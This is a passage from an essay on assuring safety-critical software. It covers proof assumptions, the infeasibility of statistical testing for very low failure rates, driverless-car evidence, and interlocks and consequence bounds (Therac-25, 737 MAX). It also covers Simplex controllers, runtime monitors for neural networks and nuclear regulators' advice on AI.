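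The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) treats operators and users as components of a system. If an aircraft is safe only when its pilots behave in a certain way, its safety case should include their training and an estimate of how often they make mistakes. The council's committee also judged that circumstances a specification omits or handles wrongly cause far more failures than simple coding errors do. This is expert opinion, and Jackson says there is almost no data on what causes software to fail.

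### Fetzer's objection

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that nobody can prove a running program correct in the way that mathematicians prove theorems. He distinguished two meanings of "program". A program can be a mathematical object, a list of instructions for an abstract machine. We can define that machine to obey its instructions and prove what it will do. But a program can also be something that makes a physical computer behave in a certain way. Claims about the computer depend on premises such as "this circuit adds the two numbers". We learn by observation whether these premises are true, and they could be false tomorrow. So no proof can guarantee what the physical machine will do.

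Arithmetic has the same limitation. One plus one is two, but a litre of water mixed with a litre of alcohol makes less than two litres. The theorem is still true, but using it to predict the volume wrongly assumes that the volumes of these liquids add up.

The article drew angry letters from computer scientists. Many agreed that a proof is about a model, but replied that all engineering relies on models. An engineer calculates the load on a bridge from a model of steel, and the calculation is useful even though the builder still has to inspect the beams for cracks.

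This reply seems right to me as an account of engineering, but Fetzer was right about the logic, and his point matters whenever someone presents a proof as a guarantee about a machine. The practical question is how much doubt remains once the proof is done. If a theorem is valid and its limit is safe, harm can occur only when at least one assumption is false. The probability of harm is therefore at most

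P(A₁ is false) + P(A₂ is false) + ... + P(Aₙ is false).

Suppose engineers estimate a 1 in 100 chance that the code contains a dangerous fault, and a 1 in 200 chance that one of the other assumptions fails. Without a proof, their upper limit on the risk is 3 in 200. A proof removes the doubt about the code and lowers the limit to 1 in 200. To lower it further, they need better evidence for the assumptions.

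Jones (2019) argued in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that a specification is a second program. A proof therefore only shows that two programs agree, and both may contain the same mistake. Another engineer replied that proofs can show that no input causes an overflow, which no feasible amount of testing can do. Jones accepted that this is sometimes possible, but doubted that it often works when many variables depend on one another.

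The same mistake can appear in both the specification and the program, as when someone types 250,000 instead of 25,000 in each. But a specification can be much shorter than the program and avoid most of the ways the program can go wrong. The rule r × t ≤ 25,000 uses ordinary mathematical integers, so it cannot have the overflow that made the program unsafe.

### From the patient to the processor

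Jackson recommends that engineers state the critical property in terms of the physical world, then trace it back through the equipment to the code. For a radiotherapy machine, the property is that the patient does not receive an excessive dose. Showing that the software computes the beam settings correctly, or even that the beam has a limited strength, is not enough.

Ernst, Grossman and colleagues at the University of Washington applied this approach to the university's neutron therapy machine in *A Dependability Case Language for a Radiation Therapy System*. They start from a claim about the machine's physical behaviour and aim to show that it holds across every layer of the system, using evidence from design, testing, proof and review. Cases written in ordinary prose are hard to develop, check and maintain, so the group designed a language for writing them.

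The group reported in 2016 that no single tool suited the machine's software, electronics and physical parts. They built specialised tools to verify individual components, and another tool to check that the components' properties together imply that the whole machine is safe. This work uncovered safety-critical flaws in a version of the control software that the hospital had not yet released.

Proof suits the software and the step that combines the claims, and the other claims need tests, measurements or review. The invented hospital could divide its own case in this way:

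| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The settings belong to this patient and this machine | A second person's check and a daily calibration |
| The patient receives at most 1.2 times the predicted dose | Measurements in a water tank and a review of possible hardware failures |
| The beam equipment receives the values that the software computed | Tests with the real equipment |
| The predicted dose is at most 2.5 gray for all accepted settings | Proof |
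| The processor follows the model used in the proof | Tests that compare the two |
| Together, these claims limit the dose to 3 gray | Proof, after experts have reviewed the wording |

Mistakes can still arise when two claims are combined. If the dose rate is per second in the equipment test but per minute in the proof, both can succeed and the patient could still receive 60 times the intended dose. If engineers write both claims in the same formal language, with units, a tool can detect the mismatch.

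A safety case of this kind for the A320 would have included the claim that both shock absorbers are compressed whenever the aircraft has landed. Listing the claim separately would have required evidence for it from flight tests and pilots, but somebody would still have had to think of a fast landing on one wheel in the rain.

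## What testing and operating experience can show

Nobody can promise that a machine will never fail dangerously, because sensors break, memory bits flip and people make mistakes. A safety case therefore usually claims that dangerous failures are rare enough, which requires a maximum permitted failure rate and evidence that the system stays within it. Testing can provide such evidence even when nobody understands how the program works, which makes it attractive for neural networks. But a lower permitted failure rate requires more testing.

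### One failure in a billion hours

For a system in continuous control, such as a flight computer, engineers limit the number of dangerous failures per hour. A reactor's emergency shutdown system does nothing most of the time, so they instead limit its *probability of failure on demand* (pfd), the chance that it fails to act when needed.

In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure condition is one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people. Each should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The American regulator's guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), traces this number to the British officials who certified Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that system failures caused a tenth of them. All system failures together should therefore cause less than one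 severe accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard was impractical, so the officials assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, starts from a higher accident rate, four per million hours in the 1970s, and describes 10⁻⁷ as a deliberate improvement. Both accounts then divide 10⁻⁷ by 100, the assumed number of failure conditions, to get 10⁻⁹. Nobody had counted the failure conditions, so the result is best read as an order of magnitude.

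*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applies the limit to a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. Over about 100 million flight hours, or nine hours a day for each aircraft, a failure condition exactly at the limit has a probability of about 0.1 of occurring at least once. If all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, the expected number of accidents would be about ten. The FAA says that the numbers are not goals for the accident rate, and it does not accept a calculation alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

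### How much failure-free testing a target needs

Suppose a system has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of p, and testers present it with n demands, chosen independently from those it will meet in use. It passes them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. To have 95 per cent confidence that p is below a target, the testers choose n so that a system exactly at the target would pass every test only 5 per cent of the time. For a small target, n times the target must then be ln 20, or about 3. For 99 per cent confidence, it must be ln 100, or about 4.6.

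The number of failure-free demands is therefore 3 divided by the target, or 4.6 divided by the target. The same rule gives the number of hours when the target is a rate per hour:

| Target | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| pfd of 10⁻³ | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| pfd of 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

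If each demand takes ten minutes to simulate, 4,600 demands take about a month on one test rig, and 46,000 take most of a year. Three billion hours is about 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying nine hours a day, would need about 900 years to fly that many hours. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) write in *Software safety* that statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates only as low as 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour.

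*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, is the best-known statement of the problem. They use a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times as strict as 10⁻⁹ per hour. A system exactly at that target fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers running ten copies at once would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

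Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely have to act. If the real system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can reach the same target in about 16 months. This is encouraging for emergency shutdown systems, but slower systems often take longer to respond, and someone also has to check whether each response was correct.

The choice of demands matters as much as their number. The radiotherapy machine's faulty dose check handles every ordinary session correctly, so a million ordinary sessions would not reveal the fault. The check is meant to stop overdoses, so a demand on it is an attempt to give one. Suppose a staff member means to enter a rate of 100 for 200 seconds but types 2,000 seconds. The true product is 200,000, or 20 gray, but the 16-bit processor stores 3,392, and the program permits the session. Testers who imitated real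 typing errors would probably find this fault within a few attempts.

### Are software failures random?

Daniels and Tudor object to the whole method in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022). A program does not wear out, and if it fails in certain circumstances, it will always fail when exactly those circumstances recur. They argue that a failure rate makes no sense for something that is either right or wrong.

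The usual reply is that the randomness lies in the demands on the software. A fault may be certain to cause a failure when the right input arrives, but nobody knows when that will be. Rushby (2013), in *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software*, therefore considers statements about the probability of software failure perfectly reasonable. This seems right, though it makes the probability a property of the program in a particular use. If the use changes, the old number no longer applies, as when Ariane 5 reused software written for Ariane 4.

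Daniels and Tudor also give examples in which the formula misleads even when the software is used in the same way. A program that counts its own runs in 16 bits may work 65,535 times and fail on the next. A program that mishandles 29 February and starts on 1 March 2016 will run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fail on 29 February 2020.

Testers can deal with both examples if they define a demand carefully. If the first program keeps counting until someone restarts it, one demand is the whole period between restarts, so a short run provides very little evidence. For the second, they can set the clock to random dates. Since 29 February comes once in 1,461 days, about 4,400 random dates give a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault. A few hours of these tests provide more evidence than four years of operation. But someone has to suspect that the date matters, and the formula does not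 show when the tests omit a relevant condition.

Updates are a more serious difficulty. Daniels and Tudor say that any change to the software restarts the count, unless someone can justify keeping the earlier results. Engineers could sometimes do this by proving that the new version gives the same outputs as the old one for every input on which safety depends. Without such a justification, a program updated every month never accumulates more than a month of evidence.

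If the program fails once during the test, testers can continue the count as long as they leave the program unchanged. For 95 per cent confidence, the total test length must then be 4.7 divided by the target failure rate, instead of 3 divided by that rate. But few people would leave a known dangerous fault in place, and repairing it creates a new program, so the count must restart.

The international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, but the aviation standard DO-178C states that current methods of predicting software reliability do not give results that deserve confidence.

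### What a clean record predicts

A confidence level of 95 per cent means that a system exactly at the target would usually have failed the test. It is not the probability that this particular system meets the target, which also depends on what people knew about it before the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what a successful test implies for someone who knows nothing else about the system.

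They treat every failure rate λ as equally plausible at the start. A system with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so after a failure-free test of that length, each rate has a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over all rates gives

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. Its chance of running another 9,000 hours without failing is one in ten.

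Littlewood and Strigini concede that it is unrealistic to assume engineers know nothing about their own product before testing it. They also considered someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of surviving a million. In their examples, that person had to believe before the test that the chance was already almost even, because 1,000 hours without failure hardly changes the estimate for a million.

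Repairing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. The faults that cause failures most often are found early, so later repairs remove faults that cause them less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

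Butler and Finelli extended this pattern for a small experimental program in which testers had found six faults. If the pattern continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Widely used products accumulate very long operating records. Rushby estimated in 2013 that airliners had flown enough hours without a software-caused crash to support a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, and perhaps below 10⁻⁸. This record is impressive, but it came from flights already carrying passengers, and it covered existing designs. Later in the decade, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after new flight control software acted on faulty sensor readings.

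### Miles without a driver

Unusually, developers of self-driving cars can collect evidence on public roads and compare it with a human record. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how much driving this would take, using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car's rate is no higher, its developer needs 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

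A commercial taxi service can cover that distance, which seemed out of reach for a test programme. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published a peer-reviewed comparison based on 56.7 million miles. The taxis had far fewer crashes with injuries than estimated for human drivers in the same areas, and more than 80 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury.

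Injuries are common enough for 56.7 million miles to provide good evidence about them, but deaths are too rare. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is only 0.6, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 54 per cent chance of causing none. The comparison therefore can't show whether the taxis cause fewer deaths, though fewer serious injuries are a reason to expect it. The researchers work for the company whose cars they assessed, so independent replication would be valuable.

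Waymo regularly changes its software, so the 56.7 million miles combine the records of many versions. On a strict reading, the count restarts with each new version. It is more practical to treat the miles as evidence of how well the company develops and releases software. They then support a claim about the next version only if it resembles the earlier ones and somebody has checked that it is no worse.

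A low average failure rate can also hide a much higher rate in some conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that a single failure probability rarely suits a machine-learning component, because its performance depends so much on the situation. A camera system, for example, is more likely to miss a pedestrian in heavy rain than in clear weather. If one per cent of the 56.7 million miles were driven in heavy rain, having no failures in those miles would show only that the failure rate in heavy rain is below about one per 190,000 miles.

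Herd and colleagues instead keep a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night, and weight these estimates by how often the conditions occur. When they tried this on a neural network that detects people in road images, they found weak spots and gaps in the data that a single estimate had hidden. But each situation needs its own evidence, and there is very little for rare situations.

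### Starting from a proof

Engineers usually have some evidence about a program before they test it, such as a proof, a careful review or experience with similar programs. This evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed.

Rushby, in work with Littlewood, calls a program *perfect* if it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. This is a stronger property than correctness, since the specification may be wrong. A perfect program never fails critically, so

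P(failure on a demand) = P(not perfect) × P(failure on a demand, if not perfect).

Engineers who test a reactor's shutdown system for a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴ in effect assume that the program is imperfect. If other evidence justifies putting the probability of imperfection at 0.1, the tests only have to support a pfd of 10⁻³ for an imperfect program. At 99 per cent confidence, that reduces the number of test demands needed from 46,000 to 4,600.

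This does reduce the testing needed, but it changes the claim slightly, because the product is an average over what the engineers believe. If one program in ten has a pfd of 10⁻³ and the rest never fail, the average is 10⁻⁴, but one program in ten misses that target by a factor of ten. The multiplication also assumes that the engineers' beliefs about the two factors are independent.

A method called *conservative Bayesian inference* avoids some of these problems. The engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, and assume the worst about everything else. Suppose they are 90 per cent sure that the program is perfect and have no idea what its pfd is otherwise. The worst case is a pfd just above the target of 10⁻⁴, since a higher one would be more likely to show up in testing. After n failure-free demands, the probability that the program misses the target is at most

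0.1x ÷ (0.9 + 0.1x), where x = (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ.

This falls to 5 per cent after about 7,500 demands and to 1 per cent after about 24,000. Without the initial belief, reaching these levels takes 30,000 and 46,000 demands.

If the engineers had been 99 per cent sure at the start, they could have claimed 99 per cent confidence without running any tests. The calculation is therefore only as reliable as the initial belief. A proof does not automatically justify an initial confidence of 90 per cent, because its specification or another assumption may be wrong.

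A method's record on earlier projects could help in estimating the probability that it will succeed on the next one. If it has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put that probability at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight successes would justify 90 per cent, and 98 would justify 99 per cent. Cheap AI-written proofs could make long records much easier to build, but somebody would have to track how the verified programs perform in service, and the record would apply to the next program only if that program were similar to the earlier ones.

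The tests must also be able to expose the mistakes that the proof missed. If the engineers who wrote a mistaken specification also decide which test results are right, the program will pass every test. More tests of this kind would raise the calculated confidence without making the machine safer.

Even with a good proof, testing cannot realistically show that software meets aviation's target. Someone who starts 90 per cent sure that a flight computer is perfect still needs about 750 million failure-free hours to be 95 per cent sure that its failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on software this much. They cite British nuclear guidance that barred engineers from assuming a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. If a plant needed a lower risk than that, separate equipment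 had to provide the rest of the protection.

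## Limiting the harm a software error can do

Nuclear engineers add separate protective equipment when they aren't allowed to rely on software beyond a certain point, and a hospital can do the same. It can work out how much radiation a patient could receive if the dose program made the worst possible error, instead of estimating how often the program will be wrong. If that amount is tolerable, the safety case depends much less on the program being right.

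A *consequence bound* is a limit on the harm that can follow whatever the software does, enforced by something other than that software. Engineers argue for one in four steps:

1. They assume that the software may produce any output at any moment, including outputs that no known fault would cause.
2. They trace each kind of output through the equipment to the people it could hurt.
3. They install a limit that stops the harm at a chosen level, and that the software cannot switch off, reset or adjust.
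4. They argue for the limit itself, including how often it may fail and why a problem that upsets the software would not also disable it.

Because the first step already allows for every output, the method is attractive for programs that nobody can prove correct or test thoroughly. The argument is the same whether a program has three hundred settings or a billion learned weights.

Some limits are physical. A motor may be too weak to crush a hand, a vehicle too slow to kill, or a tank too small to hold an explosive quantity. These limits need no sensors and don't have to act in time, so they are very dependable, but they also restrict what the machine can usefully do.

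An *interlock* blocks an action unless some condition is true. For example, a switch on the treatment room door wired into the radiation beam's power supply cuts the power when the door is open, even if the software checked the door before it was opened.

A *runtime monitor* takes measurements while the system operates, and overrides it or shuts it down when it approaches a limit. Monitors restrict the system less than physical limits do, but they need sensors, a calculation and enough time to act.

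### Calculating the worst overdose

So far the invented radiotherapy machine has had no separate device to measure the dose. Suppose the hospital now adds a radiation detector in the path of the beam, with its own electronics, which cuts the beam's power when the session's total reaches 2.6 gray. The true dose may be up to 5 per cent above the reading. The beam also stays on for a moment longer, while the detector registers the dose and the switch opens. If R is the highest dose rate that the hardware can produce, the patient receives at most

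2.6 × 1.05 + R × (detection delay + shut-off delay).

At the machine's usual rate of 0.01 gray per second, a total delay of 0.2 seconds adds only 0.002 gray. But the argument must hold for any output, so R must be the highest dose rate the hardware can deliver. If that is 1 gray per second, the delay adds 0.2 gray and the worst dose is 2.93 gray, just within the top claim's limit of 3 gray. If it is 10 gray per second, the same delay adds 2 gray and the worst dose is 4.73 gray. The hospital would then have to shorten the delay to 27 milliseconds or fit a power supply that limits the beam to a lower dose rate.

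With this device, the overflow in the dose check matters much less. The staff member who enters a rate of 300 for 200 seconds still gets permission for a 6-gray session, but the beam stops at about 2.7 gray. It stops at the same point if someone types 2,000 seconds instead of 200.

The calculation holds only if an instrument can measure the harm, or something closely tied to it, and the system can reach a safe state, such as the beam being off, in time. The device must also have its own sensors and power. In the session with the power dip, the patient received 1.8 gray before the dip and 2 gray after it. If the device loses its running total in the dip, it counts only the 2 gray delivered afterward and does not stop the beam. With a battery, it keeps the total and stops the beam when the combined dose reaches 2.6 gray.

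The software must not set the limit either. If it sent the device a limit of 25 gray, one typing error could defeat both protections. A hospital that wants to give some patients 8 gray could have a physicist use a key to change the limit on the device itself.

The 2.6-gray limit is a compromise. A limit of 2.05 gray would allow only a smaller overdose, but a 5 per cent error in the reading would interrupt some ordinary 2-gray sessions, and staff would soon look for a way to switch the device off.

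The safety case now needs evidence that the device works, which is fairly easy to get because the device does so little. If each trial takes ten seconds, 4,600 trials without a failure take about 13 hours and give 99 per cent confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below one in 1,000. But the device does not protect a patient who receives somebody else's treatment or whose beam misses the tumour, so the case still needs evidence about those hazards.

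### The Therac-20 and the Therac-25

Comparing two radiotherapy machines, the Therac-20 and the Therac-25, is close to a natural experiment. According to Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) helped develop the Therac-20 from an older machine that already worked without a computer. Adding the computer only made the machine more convenient to use. The Therac-20 kept mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL designed the later Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. The two machines shared some software routines.

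Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses from AECL's eleven Therac-25 radiotherapy machines, and some of them died. The machine treated shallow tumours with a weak electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator quickly corrected the treatment mode on the screen. Because several parts of the program ran at once and shared data without proper coordination, the machine mixed settings from both modes and turned on the strong beam with no target in its path. Physicists later estimated that the first patient at Tyler received between 165 and 250 gray in less than a second. A dose monitor that took 0.2 seconds to act would have been far too slow, so the machine needed an interlock that kept the beam off unless the right equipment was in place.

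*The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that the Therac-20 contained the same software error as the Therac-25, but its interlocks prevented the consequences. Nobody recognised the error in the Therac-20 until after the Therac-25 accidents. The comparison is imperfect because the machines differed in other ways and nobody counted how often the error occurred on the Therac-20. Still, the interlocks directly explain why the error injured nobody on the Therac-20, even though it killed patients on the Therac-25.

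The interlocks also hid the error. When a safeguard prevents accidents, engineers learn little about the underlying faults unless someone records and investigates each time it acts. An error-free record on the Therac-20 would have been poor evidence that the same routines were safe on a machine without its interlocks.

In its safety analysis of March 1983, AECL assumed that extensive testing had reduced software errors, and it apparently excluded any that remained. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode, without justifying either number. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the clinic's consultant recommended a separate sensor for the position of the turntable that moved equipment into the beam. In November the Canadian authorities asked for more hardware interlocks. The two overdoses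 at Tyler followed in March and April 1986. AECL recalled the machine in 1987 for design changes that included hardware safeguards against software errors.

An interlock works the same way whether a wrong output comes from a coding error or a mistaken specification. Leveson and Turner, like the National Research Council's committee, blame mistaken requirements more often than faulty code, so limiting the harm an error can do is more useful than the Therac-25 case alone would suggest.

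The Burr Proton Therapy Center in Boston uses both software and separate hardware. Near, Milicevic and colleagues (2011) explain in *A Lightweight Code Analysis and its Role in Evaluation of a Dependability Case* that the beam passes through a chamber that checks the dose a second time before the beam reaches the patient. A completely separate system of logic circuits and relays can shut off the beam if the dose reaches a preset overdose level.

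The centre's control software has about 250,000 lines of C. The researchers examined whether it inserts a block into the beam when someone opens the treatment room door during a session. They had to follow only the 1,026 lines that connect the two events. They found no bugs, but their tool left 20 conditions for people to check, some of which concerned the event log. The software wrote to the log before it inserted the block, so a full disk might have kept the block out of the beam. Without the separate hardware, this could have endangered a patient. The researchers recommended inserting the block first.

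### The Boeing 737 MAX

A limit on each action may not limit the total harm. The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS, which tilted the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In the early design, one activation could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could activate again five seconds later, and it could keep doing this for as long as the sensor reading stayed high.

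The stabiliser could tilt nose-down by a little under 5 degrees. At 0.6 degrees per activation, reaching that limit would have taken about eight uncorrected activations, but at 2.5 degrees it took only two. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor repeatedly activated MCAS, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

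Boeing's hazard analysis considered MCAS moving the stabiliser without cause and rated the effect in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Boeing assumed that the pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. It also assumed that they would undo each movement completely, so repeated activations would be no worse than one. If they undid only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, ten activations would leave the stabiliser 5 degrees out of position. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced a failed sensor, which would also have set off other alarms and made the problem harder to recognise.

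The limit of 2.5 degrees was part of the flight control software, so the only separate protection was the crew. They could cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and move the stabiliser with a hand wheel. In the second accident the pilots cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel.

Boeing's redesign compares readings from both sensors, allows only one activation per event, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column. The limit applies to the total effect on the stabiliser, so the pilots can stay in control without first diagnosing the fault.

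### Switching to a simpler controller

Cutting the power makes a radiation beam safe, but an aircraft or a chemical plant has to keep running. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described Simplex, a design for such systems. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify thoroughly, and a switch that hands control to the simple one when the complex one goes wrong. Crenshaw (2008), whose thesis Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

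For example, suppose a fast, complicated program sorts a list, and a checker tests whether the result is in order and contains the same items. If the result is wrong or late, the system runs bubble sort, a slow method that is easy to prove correct. The combination always sorts correctly, whoever wrote the fast program. The proof only has to cover bubble sort, the checker and the switching code, and show that the fast program cannot alter their memory. Foo stresses in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a summary of Sha's paper, that the simple, reliable core matters more than how different the two programs are.

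A moving machine has to switch to its simple controller while that controller can still prevent harm. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second, can speed up or slow down by up to 1 metre per second every second, and needs 0.1 seconds to switch controllers. Braking from 2 metres per second takes 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2 metres. But the complex controller might accelerate at the full rate during the 0.1 seconds before the switch is complete. The robot would then cover 0.205 metres, reach 2.1 metres per second and need another 2.205 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to begin at least 2.41 metres away from a person standing still.

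Some monitors adjust a command instead of taking over. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes this for laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the equipment is within its limit and zero at the limit. The monitor makes the smallest change to each command that keeps h from falling faster than a set multiple of its current value. For a heater with a limit of 100 °C, h could be 100 minus the temperature. If the multiple is 0.1 per second, the temperature may rise by up to 4 degrees per second at 60 °C, by 0.5 degrees per second at 95 °C, and not at all at 100 °C. The monitor would leave a command to heat by 2 degrees per second unchanged at 60 °C, but reduce it to 0.5 at 95 °C. The monitor can't guarantee that the equipment stays within its limit if no available command is safe, for example because a reaction produces heat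 faster than the equipment can remove it.

A monitor can also make a difficult proof more manageable. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) studies a simulated satellite approaching another. A neural network scores every position and velocity, and if the scores satisfy certain conditions everywhere, this proves that the satellite never enters an unsafe state. For one eight-layer network, a tool that tried to check the conditions everywhere had not finished after two hours.

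The researchers' monitor instead works out which states the satellite could reach in the next few seconds, given the limits on its thrust, and checks the conditions only in those states. If each of the six quantities that describe the satellite is sampled at 100 points, checking the whole space means checking 10¹² points, while a single path needs only about 100. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, and the satellite received a new command every 100 milliseconds.

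The monitor found violations in more runs when it looked further ahead. Out of 323 runs on the same eight-layer network, it found violations in 5 when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A violation does not always mean that the satellite is about to become unsafe, because the satellite may never reach the state where the condition fails. But a monitor that looks only a short way ahead may leave too little time to respond. Henzinger and colleagues warn that a satellite already close to the edge of the safe region may cross it before the fail-safe can act.

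Monitors are software too, and their errors matter more because so much depends on them. NASA uses a tool called Copilot to turn short descriptions of monitors into C programs. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that tries to prove that each monitor's C program behaves as described. The verifier exposed several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe use of memory and a function whose C code gave a different result from the description when the input was 0. The project took just under a year, much less time than verifying a whole compiler usually takes.

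### Monitors around neural networks

A dose detector measures radiation directly. Monitoring a network that detects pedestrians is harder, because the monitor may have no independent way to check whether a pedestrian is there.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor on such a network in a driving simulator. Their safety rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of the images. In 100 runs with difficulties such as rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke this rule in 31 without giving any sign of a problem. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. This is promising, but because the sample of 31 failures is small, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 99 per cent.

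In the other two failures, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule only concerned pedestrians, so the monitor raised no alarm. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. Such a rule is useful in a simulator, which has a record of what each object is. To apply it on the road, a car would need another source of information, such as a heat camera.

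The monitor gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but the researchers calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent. A car that braked for no reason in one of every 28 runs would be unusable, and needless braking can also cause accidents. If a monitor stops a car without cause once every 10,000 kilometres, and one in 1,000 of those stops leads to a collision, the monitor causes one collision every 10 million kilometres. It then improves safety only if it prevents more than one equally serious collision over the same distance.

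False alarms were a much bigger problem in an experiment on landing aircraft. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested a network that finds the runway in an image. It made an error on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were not in its training data. They added three monitors. The first checked that the aircraft's position and angle were within the range the network was designed for, the second compared features such as brightness with those of the training images, and the third looked for unusual values inside the network.

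Together the monitors reduced undetected errors to 10.5 per cent of all images. But they rejected 40.8 per cent of all images, including 31.1 per cent that the network had handled correctly. The network was still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images they accepted, only slightly less than before. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have reduced undetected errors to about 12 per cent, so most of the improvement came from using fewer images.

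The network was wrong on 38 per cent of the images rejected by the third monitor, which looked inside the network, compared with 21 or 22 per cent for the other monitors. The brightness monitor was more useful when the researchers damaged the images. With strong out-of-focus blur, it rejected every image, and the network would have been wrong on 62 per cent of them. With medium blur like that of frosted glass, the network was wrong on 38.6 per cent of images, but the brightness monitor caught errors on only 6 per cent.

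Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too much for safety-critical use, even though an aircraft takes many images during one approach and a real system could do without some of the rejected ones. Their results are a good reason to ask how many errors remain and how many correct outputs are lost whenever someone claims that a monitor makes a neural network safe.

### Advice from nuclear regulators

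The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) recommend limiting the harm an AI failure can do. Their paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. If a failure could be serious and people have no time to check the output, either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to limit the effects of its failure.

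The regulators suggest that it may often be best to put the simplest possible technology alongside the AI, so that unknown failures cannot cause harm. They want several independent layers of defence, with none relied on alone. For some uses, they say, a failure may be so severe that an operator would find it very hard to justify using AI at all. For others the risk may be worth taking, as when an AI-controlled machine might damage the sealed box in which it handles radioactive material but would spare workers a radiation dose.

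An AI system can affect nuclear safety indirectly. In one example, an AI system analyses maintenance records and recommends less work on a power station's turbine. With less maintenance, the turbine shuts down unexpectedly more often, and each time the reactor's emergency shutdown system may have to act. If that system fails once in 10,000 demands, an increase from one demand a year to five raises the expected failure rate from once in 10,000 years to once in 2,000. Engineers who trace the harm an AI system could do therefore have to check whether it increases the demands on the equipment meant to limit that harm.

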